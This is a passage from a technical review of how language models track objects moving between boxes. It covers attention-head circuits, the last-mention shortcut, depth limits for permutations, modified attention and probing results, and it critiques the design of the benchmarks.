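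| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | the box's letter in the description | collect information about the clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | the same letter in the question | pick up the position of the matching clause |
| Position transmitters | 7 | the last token | bring that position to the end of the text |
| Value fetchers | 40 | the last token | use the position to find the object and copy it |

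Another transplant provides evidence that the circuit works by position. In one text, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In a second text, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C, and the question is about Box C. If the researchers copy the position signal from the second text into the first, the model tends to answer "cross" rather than "document" or "computer". The cross is the third object in the first text, as the computer is in the second.

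When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, Llama-7B kept its full 66% accuracy. When they kept the same number of randomly chosen heads instead, accuracy fell to about zero. The circuit's heads also recovered most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Copying the value fetchers' output from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Arithmetic training therefore seems to have improved a lookup method that Llama already had.

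The heads may not divide as neatly into four groups as the original description suggests. Llama-7B still got 19% of the questions right after the researchers removed all the value fetchers, so other heads can do some of the same work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had two automated systems built on Claude Opus 4.1 re-examine the heads. Both found several value fetchers whose behaviour did not consistently match the original description. The systems are not independent checks because they use the same model, but one of the original researchers co-led the later paper and treats the discrepancy as a real problem with the labels.

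### Binding without updating

The task that Prakash and colleagues call entity tracking tests only binding, a model's internal association of an object with its box. Each box appears in one clause before the question, and no later text changes what the box contains. If the text went on to say "Move the computer from Box C to Box A", a lookup that finds the clause about Box C and copies its object would still answer "computer" for Box C. The circuit, as the researchers describe it, has no mechanism for cancelling the old association or adding a new one.

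FLoat got 82% on the static version, but in the full task it named the contents of only about 6% of the affected boxes.

Follow-up tests of the position signal suggest one reason why operations could make tracking harder. The transplant succeeded in 35% of cases when the second text began with irrelevant words, 25% when it began with an extra clause placing an object in a box, and 20% when it mentioned additional boxes before the relevant clause. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the pairs of objects and boxes from the start of the text. Every operation adds mentions of boxes and objects, which might disrupt this numbering.

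Other work on binding supports part of this account. In *How do language models bind entities in context?*, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) found that models give an entity and its attribute matching internal labels. Tang and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that the labels reflect the order in which things appear, and that the model retrieves an object by its label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that models combine at least three binding mechanisms, and that the importance of each varies with the context. Binding by position was strongest near the beginning and end of the text. In a long boxes text, many operations fall in the middle, where a model would have to rely more on the other mechanisms. These studies explain how a model can link the apple to Box F, which is necessary for tracking, but they don't test what happens when somebody moves the apple.

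### Why the last-mention rule solves the base version

The base version adds operations, but each one names the objects it affects, so a model can use the last-mention rule. Under this rule, each object is where the last clause naming it puts it, or in no box if that clause removes it. A box then contains every object whose last mention puts it there.

No published proof that this rule is always right has turned up, but one follows from the way Kim and Schuster generate the texts. Call the description step 0 and number the operations from 1. Let L(o, t) be the location of object o after step t, and let d(t) be the destination given in operation t, which is "nowhere" for a removal. Then

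L(o, t) = d(t) if operation t names o, and L(o, t) = L(o, t − 1) if it does not.

The first half is true because the program generates only operations that are possible in the current state. If a sentence moves the apple from Box 2 to Box 5, the apple was in Box 2 and is now in Box 5. The second half is true because every operation in the base version names each object it affects. No two objects share a name, so it is always clear which object a sentence is about.

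Let k be the last step that names o. No later step can move o, so its final location is the one given at step k, regardless of what happened before. This is true of every object, so the rule gives the exact contents of every box, however many operations there are.

An example from Tang and colleagues' paper can serve as a check. The apple is in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2, while Boxes 3 to 6 hold one object each. Somebody puts the watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Suppose somebody then moves the watch from Box 1 to Box 2, so that one object changes place twice.

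| Object | Last clause that names it | Location by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| apple | Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. | Box 1 |
| peach | The peach is in Box 1. | Box 1 |
| clock | The clock and the jar are in Box 2. | Box 2 |
| jar | Remove the jar from Box 2. | nowhere |
| watch | Move the watch from Box 1 to Box 2. | Box 2 |

The rule gives the peach and the apple for Box 1, the clock and the watch for Box 2, and nothing for Box 0. Going through the operations in order gives the same result. Box 1 holds the peach, gains the watch and then the apple, and finally loses the watch, leaving the peach and the apple.

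Someone who updates the boxes one operation at a time learns that Box 1 briefly held three objects. The last-mention rule skips this intermediate state, so someone using it could look up the five objects in any order or all at once. Under that rule, a longer text means more to search but doesn't lengthen the series of dependent steps.

This shortcut is much more demanding than copying the initial description. A model that uses it has to connect later mentions of an object with earlier ones, interpret "remove" as taking things out, and select the latest of several candidate clauses. A high score on the base version is therefore good evidence that a model can do these things, but weaker evidence that it updates the contents of a box, because the task never requires updating.

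Kim and Schuster's breakdown by number of operations doesn't distinguish the two methods, because accuracy would fall with more operations under either one. A box affected by many operations also tends to have held many different objects, and a model using the rule must check each of them and ignore several outdated clauses. A better comparison would hold the number of operations constant and vary the number of objects. For example, four operations could move one coin in and out of a box twice, or they could each involve a different object.

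Other researchers have noticed that naming the objects makes the task easier. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) examine which tracking problems different kinds of network can solve in principle. They remark that Kim and Schuster's format is not in the hardest class they consider, but that a slightly different format is. In *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, Erwan Fagnou and colleagues suspect that their version of the dataset is too easy because most of its sentences name the objects. Tang and colleagues suggest that explicit names may give a model little reason to represent the intermediate states.

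### When an operation does not name its objects

The rule fails in MoveContents. If the tea is in Box 2 and the contents of Box 2 move to Box 6, the last clause that names the tea still puts it in Box 2.

A repaired rule could start at the last clause that names the tea, find the next sentence that moves the contents of the tea's box, switch to the new box, and repeat. These steps have to happen in order, because until the model has worked out that the tea is in Box 6, it can't determine whether a later sentence about Box 6 or one about Box 4 affects the tea.

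AmbiRef creates the same problem more subtly. An operation can mention a guitar without giving its colour, so the blue guitar may have moved several times since the last clause that says "the blue guitar".

These operations can also rearrange objects in ways that no simple count measures. Suppose Box 1 holds the apple, Box 2 holds the book, and Box 3 is empty.

| Text so far | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
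|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | book | empty |
| Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3. | empty | book | apple |
| Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 1. | book | empty | apple |
| Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2. | book | apple | empty |

After three moves, the contents of Boxes 1 and 2 have changed places and Box 3 is empty again, so it can be used for the next swap. Any rearrangement, or permutation, of a set of objects can be made through a series of swaps. A long enough text can therefore put the contents of six of the seven boxes into any order, using the seventh as the spare. No move exceeds the limit of three objects per box, because each one goes into an empty box.

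The same construction works in AmbiRef. If Box 1 holds a red guitar and Box 2 a blue one, the same three moves can be written with "the guitar" in place of "the contents". Each sentence is clear to a reader who knows what the box holds, and the two guitars swap boxes without any mention of their colours. With enough colours, the text can rearrange one guitar in every box except the spare.

In a similar example from Merrill and colleagues, five people each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and they trade coins in pairs. Merrill and colleagues also show that chess can encode permutations when each move gives only the starting and finishing squares and a program has to report the final board. Standard chess notation also says what kind of piece is moving, which they note may make the problem easier. The base version of the boxes task gives a model the same kind of help.

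### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

Some changing states are easy to compute however long the text is. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a light switch. The light has changed if the number of flips is odd, regardless of their order, so a network can count all the flips at once.

Swaps are different because their order matters. If Boxes 1, 2 and 3 hold the apple, book and cup, swapping the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, then of Boxes 2 and 3, gives book, cup, apple. The same two swaps in the opposite order give cup, apple, book. Three objects can still be tracked without working through the sequence, using a method based on whether the number of swaps is odd or even and a count of three-way rotations. No such method is known for five or more objects.

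The formal argument compares networks with circuits, which are simple logical units arranged in successive stages. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. These circuits may include threshold gates, which switch on when at least a given number of their inputs are on. The larger class NC¹ lets the number of stages grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

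William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had earlier proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that combining permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the two classes are different, as most researchers in the field believe but nobody has proved, no such transformer can correctly combine sequences of these permutations of every length.

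The main subject of Merrill and colleagues' paper is a rival design, the state-space model, which seems better suited to tracking because it carries a running record from one token to the next. Its basic update is

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ is the record, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are tables of numbers, or matrices. In S4, an early model of this type, Aᵢ is the same at every step. In Mamba, a later one, it varies but only rescales each number in the record separately. The researchers prove that both designs are limited to TC⁰ as well, so the running record gives them no advantage on this problem. They call it an illusion of state. If Aᵢ can depend freely on the current token, it can also rearrange the numbers in the record, and a single layer is then enough to follow permutations of any length. An older design, the recurrent neural network, can do this too because it applies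 a more flexible update after each token.

They tested these predictions by training small networks on three kinds of sequence, each with 60 possible elements. The first used the 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The second used addition on a clock with 60 positions, where order doesn't matter. The third was in between, since order matters but circuits in TC⁰ can handle the structure.

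The recurrent network and the modified state-space model learned all three with one layer. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, both for the permutations and for the intermediate problem. The result for the intermediate problem is a reason not to read too much into the theory, because even where circuits of constant depth exist, a network might be unable to copy their method, or training might fail to find it.

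### Why 12 operations are far from the limit

The argument about TC⁰ concerns texts of unlimited length. For any fixed length there are only finitely many possible texts, so a large enough network can give the right answer for every one. The network doesn't need a layer for every operation, because it can combine operations in pairs.

Moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 2, and then the contents of Box 2 to Box 3, puts whatever was in Box 1 into Box 3. A network can combine these two operations into one without first determining what was in Box 1. If one layer combines neighbouring pairs of operations, the next can combine pairs of pairs, so four layers can cover up to 16 operations, more than the 12 in Kim and Schuster's texts. Llama-7B has 32 layers, so it would have plenty for this even after using some to process the sentences and produce the answer.

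Texts with 12 operations also can include few difficult permutations. Rotating the contents of five boxes through a spare one takes six moves, so a text can fit only two such rotations. Randomly generated texts will rarely contain even one, because adding and removing objects interrupts the sequence and many moves go into boxes that already hold something. After that, moving the box's contents moves both sets together.

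The theoretical limit on depth was therefore probably not why text-davinci-003's accuracy on MoveContents fell towards the random baseline. The model may not have learned a method for combining the moves, or it may have learned one but applied it unreliably. The results are evidence of what this model had learned, but they don't show a limit on what a transformer could learn.

### Training on unnamed contents

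Fagnou and colleagues studied the number of layers more directly. They represent a tracking problem as a graph, in which each point is the state of an entity at some stage and each arrow connects a state to one that depends on it. If the longest path in the graph has n steps, their theorem says that a transformer needs at least

⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning is the same as for combining moves in pairs. At first each point has information only about the one before it, and every layer roughly doubles how far back the information reaches. For n = 12, the formula gives four layers, and for n = 31 it gives five.

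The theorem assumes that one attention layer can connect only states that are directly linked in the graph. The researchers acknowledge that this may not always hold, since a very large network could gather information from the whole text in one layer and process it afterwards. The result also depends on what the points of the graph represent. If they are the contents of boxes, the base version has long paths, because the result of each operation on a box depends on the box's previous contents. But if they are the locations of objects, the model can read each location directly from the last clause that names the object, so the number of layers need not grow with the number of operations.

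To let one layer follow a longer path, Fagnou and colleagues changed the attention calculation. In a standard layer, a matrix A records how much each token draws from each earlier token. Multiplying A by itself gives the connections that pass through one intermediate token, A³ gives those that pass through two, and so on. Their version adds up all of these:

Y = (1 − γ)(A + γA² + γ²A³ + …)V = (1 − γ)A(I − γA)⁻¹V

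Here V holds the information that tokens pass on, Y is the layer's output, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the longer paths. With γ = 0, this is ordinary attention, and the researchers used 0.9. Because a token can draw only on earlier tokens, a computer can solve the equation efficiently without calculating the inverse.

They first tried a task made entirely of such paths. Each text has 128 numbers in 16 blocks of eight. After the first block, every number gives the position of a number in the previous block, and the network has to follow these references back to the first block. The longest path has 15 steps, so the theorem predicts that a perfect score requires at least four layers.

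They then trained networks on their two versions of the boxes task. In the default version, each text has 32 operations, and only some moves leave the contents unnamed. In the advanced version, every move leaves the contents unnamed, half the boxes start empty, and the number of operations varies from 1 to 31. The table gives the average percentage correct. For the boxes task, an answer counts as correct only if the network gets the contents of every box right.

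| Network | Following references | Boxes, default | Boxes, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 layers | 77.6 | 45.1 | 58.8 |
| Standard, 3 layers | 90.9 | 65.3 | 84.8 |
| Standard, 4 layers | 98.5 | 83.7 | 94.3 |
| Standard, 5 layers | 100 | 84.6 | 97.0 |
| With modified attention | 100 (1 layer) | 70.6 (2 layers) | 99.1 (2 layers) |

On the advanced version, a two-layer network with the modified attention in its second layer did better than a standard five-layer network and took a little over half as long to train. The modified network did worse than standard networks with four or five layers on the default version. Being able to follow long paths helps little when most sentences name the objects, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the default version is too easy.

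The two sample texts in their paper show this difference. The default sample mentions 18 objects and has 32 operations, five of which move unnamed contents. The last-mention rule still gives the right final location for every object except a cake, because later operations usually name the objects again. The advanced sample has 13 operations and ends with four objects in the boxes, and the rule gets all four locations wrong. A cigarette, for example, starts in Box B and moves to F, E, G and back to E, but it is named only in the description.

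Counting the operations that don't name their contents is therefore not enough to show how much tracking a text requires. A dataset builder could run the last-mention rule on every question and report a model's accuracy separately for the questions the rule gets wrong. This would be easy to do for MoveContents, and it would show how much of the model's score comes from those questions.

Every standard network scored lower on the default version than on the advanced one, even though the default version's demands are simpler. Its texts always have 32 operations, while the advanced texts average about nine, if the researchers' method of choosing the number works as they describe. The default texts also contain more objects, and one mistake in any box makes the whole answer wrong. A low score can therefore result from long texts and strict scoring, even when every object's location depends on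 a single clause.

Fagnou and colleagues see the advanced results as confirmation of their theorem, since the texts have at most 31 operations and the five-layer network did best. This is a weak test, because only about a fifth of the texts should have more than 15 operations, and even those will seldom contain a path of more than 15 steps. In the sample text, no object moves more than four times. Under the theorem, four layers could handle nearly all the texts, so it can't explain why five layers scored slightly higher. The results for following references are a better test, because the researchers controlled the path length. The average score first came close to 100% at four layers, as predicted, though only the five-layer network reached that level in every run.

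The modified attention did not help on ordinary text. After fine-tuning, GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, had a perplexity on web pages of 21.46 with the modified attention and 20.15 with standard attention. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The comparison favoured standard attention because GPT-2 had used it throughout pretraining. Still, the result is no evidence that long paths between unnamed states are common enough in web text to matter much for prediction.

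### What networks learn when they track permutations

In their 2025 study of shuffled objects, Li and colleagues tried to find out whether networks that get permutations right have learned to apply them one at a time or to combine them in pairs. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, of three or five objects, and trained networks on 90% of the sequences to give the arrangement after every step. Most of the networks started from Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers.

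The researchers worked out what probes could read at each layer under each possible method. If a network applied one permutation per layer, a probe at layer 5 could read the arrangement after about five steps, and each further layer would add one step. If it combined permutations in pairs, the number of steps a probe could read would double with every layer. Seven layers would then be enough for 100 permutations, since 2⁷ = 128.

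The probes showed the second pattern, with accuracy rising roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Transplanting activations from one text into another gave matching results. At deeper layers, the network could do without the activations for an increasingly long stretch at the start of the text, because later tokens already contained the combined effect of that stretch. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

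Some networks used a different method. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements (60 of the 120 for five objects). They then found the right arrangement among the rest, again by combining permutations over several layers. In these networks, probes could read the odd-or-even result from early layers, and some attention heads drew mainly on the permutations with an odd number of swaps. Networks that used the plain pairing method had no such heads.

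Both methods gave almost perfect answers up to about the length of the training sequences, then accuracy dropped sharply. Networks that used plain pairing generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. The others could still tell whether the number of swaps was odd or even after they had begun to get the arrangement wrong. Both kinds of network would have passed a test limited to the training lengths, so such a test would not have shown the difference.

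Which method a network learned depended mainly on its design and starting weights, and much less on its size. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn plain pairing, while untrained ones tended to start with the odd-or-even step. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the method. The researchers could also steer the choice by first training pretrained Pythia models to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Those models then consistently used that information in the full task.

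These results suggest that tracking doesn't require a running record. A network that combines permutations in pairs can give the right arrangement after 100 steps without first working out the arrangement after 99. For most of the computation, it stores the effect of a stretch of text, such as "whatever was in Box 1 is now in Box 3". This is still tracking by Toshniwal's definition, which requires only the correct value at a given point. Unlike the last-mention rule, it doesn't depend on the objects being named again.

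Li and colleagues caution that their internal tests can rule methods out but can't prove that a network uses a particular one. They also leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. Their networks were trained on one task with hundreds of thousands of sequences, in which each permutation was a single token and there were no sentences. The small networks trained on the advanced boxes task would be natural to test next, because they had to process English sentences as well as combine unnamed moves.

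## 2026: What models compute on the boxes task and the test items it suggested

Tang and colleagues examined the internal computations of three pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B, Code Llama 13B and Llama-3.1-70B, to see how they handle ordinary sentences about boxes. Most of the detailed results are for Code Llama 13B with the bare completion prompt, which ends with words such as "Box 1 contains the".

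### Looking for a record of every box

A model could answer a question about Box 1 in two ways. It could update a record of all seven boxes as it reads each sentence, or it could wait for the question and then collect the facts about Box 1.

To find out which, Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the". Suppose the peach starts in Box 1, and the clock and the jar start in Box 2. Someone puts the watch into Box 1 and removes the jar from Box 2, and the question is about Box 1. The table shows what each set of probes should predict.

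| Probes | What they predict about each object | Peach | Clock | Jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | which box it is in, if any | Box 1 | Box 2 | none |
| Queried box | whether it is in Box 1 | yes | no | no |
| Mention | whether the text has named it | yes | yes | yes |

The researchers trained a separate set of 100 probes for each layer, with one probe for each object name in the dataset. Most of these objects don't appear in a given text, so probes can score well just by predicting that objects are absent. The researchers therefore also report accuracy on only the objects that the text mentions.

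On those objects, the all-boxes probes for Code Llama 13B stay below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing among the eight possible answers. The queried-box probes reach nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing between yes and no. The mention probes also do well, so the final token carries some information about the whole text, but that information isn't organised by box. Llama-3.1-70B shows the same pattern.

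The figure of 0.9 is close to what a probe would score by always answering "no". By a rough calculation from the dataset's settings, an average text mentions about 12 objects and the queried box holds one or two of them, so "no" would be right nearly 90% of the time.

According to an appendix, the queried-box probes find 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they place there are actually there. Random picks from the mentioned objects would be right only about one time in eight. The final token therefore carries information about the contents of the queried box, but that information is much less complete than an accuracy of 0.9 suggests.

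Tang and colleagues also checked whether a complete record exists earlier in the text and is gone by the last token. They tried probes at the full stop after the last operation and at the other words of the question, but the probes did best at "the". They also trained probes at the box number in each operation, to see whether the model updates its record of a box when a sentence changes the contents. For Code Llama 13B, these probes identified 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%.

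The figures were only 36% and 9% even at the box number in the question, by which point Code Llama has been given all the information it needs. The contents become much easier to read over the next two words, "contains the".

### Earlier states and earlier layers

The model might still work through the operations in order after reading the question, using a few layers for each. For example, Box 1 might start with the peach, and somebody might add the watch and then the apple. If the model works through these moves in order, a probe for the peach alone should do best in an early layer, and a probe for all three objects in a later one.

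Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for each earlier state of the queried box and tested them on texts that the model had answered correctly. These probes were less accurate than probes for the final state, but their accuracy peaked in about the same layers. A model that computes only the final contents would produce this result, because the states overlap. The peach is in Box 1 at every stage, so a probe for an earlier state can identify it from the final contents.

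The researchers infer that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel once they know which box the question is about. The last-mention rule shows that the base version never requires more than this. The probes therefore show how these models solve an easy version of the problem, but not whether they could compute intermediate states if they had to.

### How "put" reuses the lookup

If Box 1 starts with the peach and somebody puts the watch into it, the model has to find one object in the initial description and the other in an operation. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads responsible for finding each kind of object, using much the same method Prakash and colleagues had used on the static version. In Code Llama 13B, they selected 106 heads for described objects and 118 for objects added later.

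Both circuits have the same four stages as the static one. One stage acts at the box number in the description or the operation, the next at the box number in the question, and the other two at the final token.

The circuits share many heads in the two stages at the final token but few in the two earlier stages. To test whether different heads did the same job, the researchers swapped the circuits' matching stages, one at a time. The swap worked best for the earliest stage, even though the circuits share few heads there. Code Llama seems to use separate heads to bind an object to a box in a description and in an operation, but the heads do similar work.

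A transplant between two texts shows that the signal is a position and not a word.

| | Initial description | Operations | Answer for Box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | apple in Box 1, jade in Box 2 | put the map into Box 3, put the photo into Box 1 | apple, photo |
| Other text | cake in Box 3, orange in Box 1 | put the pear into Box 1, put the pin into Box 3 | orange, pear |

In the other text, the right answers are the second object described and the first object put into a box. When the researchers copied the middle-layer activations at the final token from that text into the original, the model tended to predict the jade and the map, which are in the same positions in the original text, although neither is in Box 1. The model also appears to transmit both positions in the same way. The parts of the activations that the researchers selected for carrying the position of a described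 object worked just as well for an object added later, and vice versa.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a similar address for facts about people. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the order in which the text mentioned a fact explained 66%, 29% and 49%, respectively, of the question-dependent variation in activations. The identity of the person in the question explained none of it. This supports the idea that the models look up facts by position, but it doesn't explain what happens when a later sentence changes a fact.

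Code Llama 13B could do only part of the task this circuit is used for. On texts with a single "put", it gave the complete contents of the box about 19% of the time. It usually named only the described objects or only the added ones. The first object it named was right 91% of the time, and the researchers traced the circuits on those correct answers. The circuits therefore explain how the model finds each object, but not how a model assembles the full set that the scoring rule requires.

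### How "remove" marks an object

Removal is harder to trace because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the scores the model gives each object as a possible next word, using the same text with and without a removal.

In half of their 1,000 comparisons, the removal affects the queried box. For example, the apple and the cake are in Box 0, somebody removes the apple, and the question is about Box 0. In the other half, the removal affects a different box. For example, the apple and the cake are in Box 1, somebody removes the apple, and the question is still about Box 0.

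In Code Llama 13B, adding the removal raised the scores of most objects in the text. The removed object gained least, so it fell in the ranking. It fell furthest when it came from the queried box, but it also fell when it came from a different one. Tang and colleagues call this global removal, because the model seems to suppress the object everywhere instead of taking it out of one box.

They found the same pattern in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested, usually whether or not the prompt included two solved examples. Code training is probably not the cause, because the pattern also appeared in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which they count as models without code pretraining.

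However, the ranking evidence is also consistent with correct tracking. Once somebody has removed the apple from Box 1, it isn't in any box, so it would make sense for a model that tracked this correctly, but was unsure of its answer, to lower the apple's score for Box 0 too.

In a more direct experiment, the researchers trained 700 probes, one for each pair of an object and a box, to predict whether the object had never been in the box, was there now, or had been removed. Within the sentence that describes an operation, the probes worked at both the object word and the box number, but better at the number. The researchers then erased the information that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. For each operation, they did this in 100 texts that the model had originally got right.

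| Operation | Information erased at the object word | Information erased at the box number |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | the removed object returns to the answer | the removed object stays out of the answer |
| Put | the added object disappears, but other objects often do too | the added object disappears and the others usually remain |

For "remove", erasing worked in the earlier layers at the object word but in no layer at the box number. At the number, erasing over many layers at once made no difference, and neither did pushing the activations towards "there now". Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. The models apparently have information about which box lost the object but don't use it for the answer. From the probes alone, one would have concluded the opposite, since the removal could be decoded best at the box number.

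Word order makes this worse. A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so when it processes "hat" in "Remove the hat from Box 0", it hasn't reached "Box 0" yet. A mark on "hat" can reflect where the hat was before, but not the box named later in the sentence. In Tang and colleagues' texts, the object always comes before the box number. Reversing the order, as in "From Box 0, remove the hat", would show how much of the effect depends on the wording.

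The mark on the object word stays fairly steady over a long text, while the information at the box number fades. Tang and colleagues' explanation of why written-out steps help relies on this fading. The explanation makes sense for "put", where the model uses the information at the number, but it can't explain failures on removals if the model doesn't use that information for them.

They treat "move" as the other two operations combined, marking the object as removed and also as present in its new box. If the removal mark applies to every box, though, it should also suppress the object in the new one. Presumably the mark for the new box outweighs it, but the experiments don't test this.

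The rest of the removal mechanism is unknown. Transplanting a removal sentence from one text into another changed the answer as expected from a positional signal in only about 15% of cases, so "remove", unlike "put", doesn't seem to rely mainly on position. Tang and colleagues also accept that a box-specific mechanism probably exists, since objects removed from the queried box fall further in the ranking, but they think it is too weak to override the global one.

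### Why the 2023 benchmark could not reveal this

In the base version, suppressing a removed object everywhere never leads to a wrong answer. Three features of the texts guarantee this:

- No two objects share a name.
- The program removes an object only from the box that holds it.
- "Put" adds only objects that the text hasn't mentioned before.

After "Remove the jar from Box 2", no box contains a jar, and no later sentence can put one back. The right answer for every box therefore leaves out the jar, so a model can ignore the box number and still be right about the jar. Generating more questions wouldn't help, and neither would AltForms, because it changes the wording of the solved examples but keeps all three features.

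AmbiRef is a partial exception. If Box 0 and Box 2 each contain a guitar, removing the one in Box 2 should leave the one in Box 0. A model that suppresses the word "guitar" everywhere would be wrong about Box 0. But the published AmbiRef results don't separate such questions from the rest, so they can't show whether models made this error.

### Three new kinds of test item

Tang and colleagues designed three types of item that the original dataset lacks. Each one drops one of the three guarantees.

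| Item type | At the start | Operations | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op removal | pill in Box 0, hat in Box 3 | Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | hat |
| Shared name | pill in Box 0, jar and pill in Box 3 | Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | jar, pill |
| Re-introduction | apple in Box 0, peach in Box 1 | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach into Box 0. | Box 0 | apple, peach |

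A no-op is an instruction that changes nothing, in this case because the hat was never in Box 0. The researchers generated 300 texts of each type and tested Code Llama 13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The next table gives the results as percentages. "Wrongly removed" is how often the model left out the object as if it had been removed everywhere. "Found" is the share of the correct objects that the model named, and "correct" is the share of the named objects that were right. The last column shows how many of the wrong removals the researchers reversed by erasing the mark on the object word in the best single layer.

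| Item type | Model | Wrongly removed | Found | Correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op removal | Code Llama 13B | 84 | 50 | 61 | 66 |
| No-op removal | Llama-3.1-70B | 49 | 60 | 63 | 59 |
| Shared name | Code Llama 13B | 56 | 69 | 85 | 73 |
| Shared name | Llama-3.1-70B | 27 | 75 | 85 | 74 |
| Re-introduction | Code Llama 13B | 62 | 61 | 85 | 24 |
| Re-introduction | Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 99 | 97 | 50 |

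Tang and colleagues conclude that the failures confirm their prediction. Code Llama makes the predicted mistake at high rates on all three types of item. Llama-3.1-70B makes it in about half of the no-op removals and a quarter of the shared-name items, but almost never when an object returns.

### Which rules the new items catch

These items test the last-mention rule as well as global removal. The last clause that names the hat removes it, so the rule wrongly leaves Box 3 without a hat. The rule also fails on the shared-name item, because the last clause about a pill removes one, and a rule based on names can't tell the two pills apart. But it gets the re-introduction right, because the last clause about the peach puts it into Box 0.

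A slightly more careful rule passes all three. Under this rule, the last clause that names both an object and a box determines whether the object is in that box. For the hat and Box 3, that clause is the initial description, so the hat is still there, and the same is true of the pill. For the peach and Box 0, it is the sentence that puts the peach there.

| Item type | Global removal | Last-mention rule | Last clause naming both object and box |
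|---|---|---|---|
| No-op removal | wrong | wrong | right |
| Shared name | wrong | wrong | right |
| Re-introduction | wrong | right | right |

Llama-3.1-70B's pattern of errors is closer to the last-mention rule than to strict global removal, but the model follows neither consistently. It kept the object in 51% of the no-op removals and 73% of the shared-name items. In those cases, either the box number had some influence or the model failed to process the removal.

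The rule that looks for both names also solves the entire base version, where any operation that changes whether an object is in a box names the object and the box. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the old and new items without updating the contents of any box. The new items usefully test whether a model connects a removal to the right box, but they don't require it to compute one state from another. To require this, they would need operations that don't name the objects, as in MoveContents. For example, the text could move the contents of Box 3 to Box 5, remove a pill from Box 0, and then ask about Box 5.

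### How well the items isolate global removal

The no-op items read oddly. Someone who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0", when the only hat is in Box 3, might assume the writer got the box number wrong and conclude that the hat is gone. That answer would count as global removal, even if the reader had followed everything perfectly. Tang and colleagues didn't give the items to people, so nobody knows how often human readers would answer this way. The shared-name items avoid the problem because there is a pill in Box 0 to remove. Their failure rates, 56% and 27%, are lower but easier to interpret.

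Code Llama's 62% on re-introductions has a different weakness. The right answer contains an original object and an added one, and this model rarely names both even when nothing has been removed. It found 66% of the correct objects on ordinary texts with a single "put", compared with 61% on re-introductions. The datasets differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model often leaves out the peach because it generally tends to stop too early. The best control would be the same text without the peach in the initial description and without the sentence that removes it.

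Erasing the removal mark brought the peach back in only 24% of the failures, which fits this explanation. Tang and colleagues offer another reason for the low rate: the model has to put the two operations in the right order, and erasing a mark can't help with that.

For the other two types, the intervention is the best evidence that global removal causes the errors. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures, which would be hard to explain if the model had stopped early. Erasing marks isn't a practical fix, because someone has to know beforehand which removals don't apply to the queried box, and erasing every mark would bring back objects that really are gone.

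### Objections to using Code Llama 13B

Code Llama 13B is a weak basis for an account of entity tracking, especially with the completion prompt. Tang and colleagues reply that this prompt is the shortest, which kept the experiments manageable, and that empty boxes account for many of the errors. They also point out that the queried-box probes found real information, and that the model does better on single operations if only the first object it names has to be right, succeeding on 91% of texts with one "put" and 84% of texts with one removal.

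This reply is enough to justify studying how the model finds an object, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism accounts for success or failure on the full task. When the model had to list everything left in a non-empty box after one removal, it was right 32% of the time. It often listed the original contents, including the object just removed. The suppression was about as strong when the model's first answer was wrong as when it was right, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the errors on ordinary removals probably have another cause. Global removal may be a real flaw but not the main reason for Code Llama's low scores.

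The Llama-3.1-70B results partly answer the objection, because the model does much better on the full task but still makes the predicted mistake on two of the item types. They also limit the conclusion, because the model fails on only 1% of the 300 re-introductions. That is about three texts, so the intervention's 50% success rate there is almost no evidence. More importantly, the model can evidently let a later "put" override an earlier removal. Tang and colleagues' claim that all three item types produce high failure rates is true only of the smaller model.

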